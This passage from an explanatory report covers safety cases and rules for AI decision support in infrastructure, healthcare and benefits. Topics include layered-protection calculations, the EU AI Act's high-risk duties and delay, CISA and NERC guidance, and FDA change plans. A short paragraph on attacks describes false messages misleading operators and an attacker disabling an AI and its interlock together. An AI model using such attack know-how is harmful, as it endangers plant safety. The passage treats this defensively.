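The operating envelope is the speed range, pump type and sensor condition in the second row. Adelard advises limiting the envelope to conditions in which the system is safe and tests have shown the AI to be effective. For the pump, ordinary software could check the speed and the sensors' calibration dates. If either is outside the envelope, the software would hide the AI's advice and direct engineers to the fallback, which is the normal inspection schedule plus readings with a hand-held vibration meter. Engineers therefore have to stay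 practised at taking those readings.

These checks would not detect a new lubricant that changes how a worn bearing vibrates while every reading stays in its normal range. The AI adviser's confidence value would be a poor safeguard, since Adelard warns against treating such values as probabilities. The company would have to list lubricant changes among the events that require retesting.

The company also has to show that the adviser is useful. Adelard points out that a random number generator could be just as harmless if the surrounding system prevented all harm. A fair test would compare the adviser with a simple alarm that goes off when vibration exceeds a fixed level.

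If the adviser performs well for a few years, managers may want to save money by inspecting the pump less often. They could not rely on the same safety case, because it depends on the normal inspections continuing.

### How much protection a second layer adds

Suppose a plant has ten hazardous demands a year, meaning situations in which something has to act to prevent harm. An AI misses one in ten. Behind it is an interlock, a device that automatically blocks a dangerous action, which fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, the expected number of harmful events is

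10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001 per year

This is one event in a thousand years. Independence means that an AI miss makes an interlock failure no more likely. But suppose that 1% of the AI's misses have a cause that also defeats the interlock, such as a broken sensor that both use. The AI misses one demand a year on average, so

expected harm = 1 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001] ≈ 0.011 per year

Harm is now about 11 times as frequent, at one event in 91 years, even though the AI still misses one demand in ten. The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of these events, so improving the interlock would hardly reduce their frequency.

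| Design | Expected harmful events per year |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 0.001 |
| 1% of misses have a shared cause | 0.011 |
| Same, but the interlock's separate failures are ten times rarer | 0.010 |
| Same, but the AI misses half as many demands | 0.0055 |
| Only 0.1% of misses have a shared cause | 0.002 |

Operating experience can't establish that shared causes are this rare. To show with 95% confidence that they affect fewer than 1% of misses, the plant would need about 300 misses in which the interlock worked every time. At one miss a year, this would take about 300 years. Engineers therefore have to support the claim through the design. As with a language-model adviser and its checkers, they can list what each layer depends on, here covering power supplies, software suppliers and maintenance staff as well as data. They then remove or duplicate anything that appears on both lists.

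Assuming that the AI always fails, as recommended, gives 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 harmful events a year. The company then doesn't need to know how often the AI fails, but the interlock's failure rate of one in a thousand must include failures from causes it shares with the AI. If 0.01 events a year is too many, the plant needs a better interlock or another independent layer of protection.

A second AI model may be a weak additional layer because, like checkers that share their data, it may make the same mistakes as the first. The three regulators also warn that a common fault could cause identical AI software to fail at several reactors.

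### Objections to safety cases

Critics worry that safety cases turn into paperwork. A company seeking approval has a reason to look for favourable evidence, and a long document can hide a weak argument. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025), a review for the British government, makes a related criticism of nuclear regulation in general. It blames high costs and delays partly on a system that puts process before outcome and lets people excuse poor results because they followed the process well. A method that produces 34 pieces of evidence for one component could add to this problem.

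Independent challenge is the usual remedy. British nuclear practice already requires developers to show that they built a computer system well and a separate assessment to show that it is fit for use. Adelard explains that both are harder with AI because good development practice is still unsettled and assessors often can't do much more than test the model from the outside. Assessors may also share the developers' assumptions, which is itself a common cause of failure.

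Explicit counter-evidence would make it harder for a project team to explain away a bad result. Before testing, the pump company could write down which results would make it withdraw its claim, such as two missed bearings in the next 20. It could also let operators and outside experts add doubts to the safety case and require a published answer to each, though managers could still ignore the answers.

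Another objection is that probabilities for AI components have little basis. Adelard notes that a model's output can change erratically between similar inputs, so success on two test cases does not guarantee success on one between them. An AI that meets the 90% target for weld defects may therefore miss more than one in ten in service, and the AI's miss rate in the example above is just as uncertain. Such calculations are still useful for comparing designs and finding the assumptions that matter most, but a safety case should not depend on the AI's figure being right. Without any figures, however, the company could not compare the AI with human inspectors, who also miss defects.

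Attacks are harder to include in the calculation. A shared cause that affects 1% of accidental misses could affect every miss in an attack, because an attacker who can reach both the AI and the interlock will try to disable them together. The best defence is physical separation. A vibration switch with its own sensor and no network connection can't receive false messages like those that misled the simulated operators in NRT-Bench. It would still be vulnerable to a maintenance contractor with access to both systems. An attacker could also use false advice to increase the number of demands on the switch, as the turbine tool did by accident. The safety case therefore has to state who can reach each layer and what harm they could deliberately cause.

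## What the rules require as evidence

A British nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that its safety case is sound. Most other users of AI decision support face looser rules, which differ in what a supplier or operator has to show, to whom, and when.

In an invented example, a company supplies software that recommends a daily switching plan to a transmission operator, and it wants to replace the model inside. In a replay of 500 past days, the new model's plans relieve congestion better on average, but 15 of them would have overloaded a line, compared with 10 of the old model's. The rules can be compared by who would have to retest the software, what result would be good enough, and who could refuse the update.

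### When advice counts as high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include products, and safety components of products, that an outside body must already check under EU law, such as many medical devices. They also include systems with a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III.

The annex covers AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers AI that classifies emergency calls or helps dispatch ambulances, police or firefighters. The cardiac arrest alerts tested in Copenhagen would probably fall under this heading, even though a dispatcher makes the decision.

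Infrastructure has an extra condition. The AI must be intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies under the European Commission's draft guidelines if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

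An amendment in July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that optimises a factory's energy use may therefore not count as a safety component, but software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts a machine down does.

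The grid adviser is a borderline case. Its supplier might call it a cost-saving tool because it reduces what the operator pays generators. But a bad plan can overload a line and start a blackout, so the adviser's failure could endanger people. The supplier could reply that operators and a power-flow check would catch a bad plan first, although the experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt that people reliably catch mistakes.

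Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes a further exception for listed systems that are unlikely to do serious harm, such as those with no material effect on decisions. A supplier could hardly claim this exception for a system whose plans operators usually follow. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so a benefits model like Smart Check could not use it.

| Tool | Why it would be high-risk | Duties start |
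|---|---|---|
| Grid adviser | Only if it is a safety component in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Benefits screening | Annex III lists the purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency-call alerts | Annex III lists the purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis warning sold as a medical device | An outside body has to check the product | 2 August 2028 |

### What a European supplier has to show

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law. It gives the supplier of a high-risk system these main duties:

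- Risk management continues for as long as the system is in use. The supplier identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them, and tests the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has defined beforehand.
- For human oversight, the supplier designs the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, overrule its output and stop it.
- Accuracy and robustness must be "appropriate" and consistent over the system's life. The supplier states the accuracy in the instructions and makes the system resilient to faults, possibly with a back-up.
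- Cybersecurity measures have to address attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs.
- After the sale, the supplier collects and analyses data on how the system performs. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. For infrastructure, benefits and emergency-call systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance, without review by an outside body, and keeps the evidence in a technical file that authorities can demand to see. The file could include a benchmark score, but that score would not show compliance with the duties on human oversight, protection against attacks or monitoring performance after deployment.

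The organisation using the system must also assign competent people to oversee it. The organisation must monitor how the system works and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Before first use, a benefits office must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authorities. Infrastructure operators are exempt from this assessment.

Many advisers contain a model from another company. The amendment reinforces the requirement for a written agreement between the adviser's supplier and that company, and DLA Piper advises that such contracts cover testing, failure modes and model updates. Without an agreement, the grid adviser's supplier might not know that the model inside its product had changed.

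The amendment also lets suppliers and users process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias and correct it, but only under strict safeguards and if other data would not work. They have no general duty to run such tests.

### Sixteen more months

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

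The European Parliament said the reason was to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures were in place. The standards should turn words such as "appropriate" into procedures that a supplier can follow. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a supplier who follows it complies with the part of the Act it covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, but the first draft went out for public comment only that October. In July 2026, according to DLA Piper, the standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were still expected. If the duties had started without them, suppliers would have had to guess what evidence was enough, and perhaps redo the work later.

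Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the wider package of changes because they saw it as weakening existing protections. People whose benefits depend on such systems will wait 16 months longer for the duties to apply.

The delay matters more because of how the rules treat older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system sold before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The delay therefore extends the exemption to products sold during 16 more months. It also gives their suppliers a reason to put off major improvements or describe them as minor.

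### Four principles for operational technology

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in power stations and waterworks. The nearest thing is voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment.

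The first principle is to understand AI. Models can lose accuracy because of dataset shift, for instance after a change in a production process, which the agencies call drift. Staff can also lose skills they will need if the AI fails. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or what they can see and hear. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

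The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the job, since an established tool may do it. If an operator buys AI, the contract should require the supplier to disclose AI features and report signs that the system can give improper advice. The contract should also let the operator switch the AI features off. Where possible, plant data should flow out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in.

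The third principle concerns governance and testing. Operators should test first on equipment built for testing, next on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's output is no longer good or safe enough.

Under the fourth principle, oversight and fail-safe practices, operators log the AI's inputs and outputs and watch for drift. People should stay involved in critical decisions, and AI should have little active control of equipment without them. The agencies recommend points where a person has to intervene, because a fault in a system with direct control can escalate before anyone notices. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

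This advice is sound and covers most of the failures in the earlier cases. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with how often real problems occur, which would have exposed the weakness of the sepsis alerts. But an operator could follow all of the advice and still accept a poor system, because the agencies set no thresholds.

In their worked example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare" and detection "reliable". It lists the risk that staff might replace equipment too early, but not the risk that the AI might miss a failure.

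### Plans, grid standards and an inventory

NIST is planning more specific guidance for critical infrastructure. In an April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley describe a profile, a version of NIST's general AI risk framework adapted to one field. The profile would help operators turn their needs into requirements that developers and suppliers can act on, and would cover testing, resistance to attack, predictable behaviour and safe failure. Sheh and Stanley set no requirements in the note, and they ask operators where current guidance falls short.

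NERC writes the binding reliability standards for the North American grid. These mostly regulate the condition of the grid and the security of its computers, whether or not an operator uses AI. One standard requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. This check could reveal the effects of a bad switching plan, but perhaps only after someone had carried it out.

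The rule closest to covering model updates is CIP-010, a security standard for changes to important grid computers. Utilities record a baseline that includes the operating system, installed software and security patches, and they check changes against it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises the industry, warns that a supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without changing this baseline. The utility's change process might then miss the update. Even when the process catches an update, CIP-010 requires the utility to check that its security controls still work, so an update that makes the tool's advice worse could still pass.

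NERC's newest AI-related proposal addresses the electricity that data centres use and would not govern the quality of an AI adviser's recommendations. It would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent a proposal on such loads to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

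New York has started by finding out where utilities use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model each use involves.

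The order contains no findings about whether the tools work, because it only opened an inquiry, although news reports called it an audit. The commission listed its concerns, including false output, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". An inventory is still useful, because a regulator can't ask for test results for a system it doesn't know about. It would be more useful if each entry included the date of the last validation and the conditions it covered.

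### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has a more developed method for handling updates. American manufacturers normally need its permission before making a significant change to a medical device. That requirement suits a pacemaker better than a model that developers retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

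The plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, including the results a version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again, but it may not release a version that fails the plan's test.

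The main advantage is that the manufacturer has to commit to a threshold before it knows the result. But if a plan lets each version be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA first approved would prevent this.

A worthless update can also pass by luck. If each one has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure. It should also require fresh test data, since developers who keep using the same test cases gradually fit the model to them.

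Change plans apply only to software that American law treats as a medical device, and they work best for changes the manufacturer can foresee and test on stored records. A new version that sends its alerts at different times might change how nurses respond, and finding out would require a silent trial followed by a trial with staff.

Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the supplier planned in its original assessment is not a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment. However, the European supplier of a grid adviser approves its own plan, while the FDA reviews an American manufacturer's.

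### One update under each rule

The table applies each rule to the grid adviser. The last row imagines that a grid regulator had adopted the FDA's method.

| Rule | Who retests | Against what threshold | Who can stop the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the adviser is high-risk | The supplier, with a new full assessment if the change is substantial | One the supplier defines beforehand | The supplier or the authorities; the operator must suspend use if it sees a risk |
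| December 2025 principles | The operator, on test equipment first | One the operator chooses | The operator, if the contract allows it |
| NIST's concept note | No requirement | None | Nobody |
| CIP-010, if it covers the adviser | The utility, if the baseline changes | Security controls still work | The utility |
| New York's order | No requirement | None | Nobody |
| A change plan like the FDA's | The supplier | One the regulator has approved | The supplier must withhold a failed version; the regulator can reject the plan |

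Under most of these rules, the new model could pass or fail depending on the wording of the threshold. It passes if the requirement is better congestion relief on average. It also passes if it must not be significantly worse than the old model, because the difference between 15 and 10 unsafe plans in 500 is too small to be statistically significant. It fails if the limit on unsafe plans is 2.5%, because 3% of its plans are unsafe.

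The significance test is the weakest of these protections, because a supplier can pass it by testing too little. If the two models' true error rates were 2% and 3% and their mistakes were unrelated, the test would need about 3,800 days of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten years, and the grid would change in that time. A better rule would require the supplier to show that the new model is not worse by more than a stated margin, so that too little data counts against the update.

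The operator's power to refuse a new model also depends on how the supplier delivers it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the old version may become unavailable when the new one is released, leaving the operator to either accept the new model or turn the adviser off. The operator would have a real choice if the contract gave it notice, time to test the new model on records of its own difficult days, and the right to keep the old version for a while. A security fix may need to be installed sooner, with the adviser switched off until retesting is complete.

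### Flexible rules and fixed thresholds

The best argument for flexible rules is that one number rarely suits every site. Health systems needed very different alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model to catch the same share of cases. Fixed tests also encourage suppliers to build for the test, as in the grid challenge where opening a line cancelled attacks. A standard that was hard to meet when officials set it may also be easy for a model released two years later.

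Flexibility also lets an organisation match the evidence to the harm a tool could cause. A tool that ranks trees for trimming near power lines doesn't need the same proof as one that recommends switching during a storm. If the law required 3,000 plans without a failure before every update, an operator with one plan a day might never install an improvement.

When a supplier chooses its own threshold, it can choose one that its product already meets. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy is difficult for regulators to enforce and makes products difficult for buyers to compare. It also leaves small organisations, which have the fewest specialists, to negotiate what "appropriate" means with large suppliers. A fixed threshold gives a town's water company the same protection as a national grid operator, and it gives staff a clear reason to say no when managers want to launch a system that misses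 it.

The two approaches can apply to different parts of the system. Grid operators already have a fixed requirement, the N-1 criterion, which says the grid must survive the loss of any one component. It limits the consequences of a plan, so it applies equally to plans from an engineer, a neural network or a simpler program. Regulators could keep such strict limits and let operators choose the tests for each model, provided that operators record the pass mark before they see the results. The limits protect people only if someone checks each plan against them using data that the plan's source can't corrupt.

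Benefits offices have no engineering limit to apply, so someone has to decide how many blameless applicants the office may investigate for each serious error it finds, and whether that burden may differ between groups. Testing can measure both but can't determine what is acceptable. A council or parliament therefore has good reason to set the limits in public, before a supplier proposes ones that suit its model.
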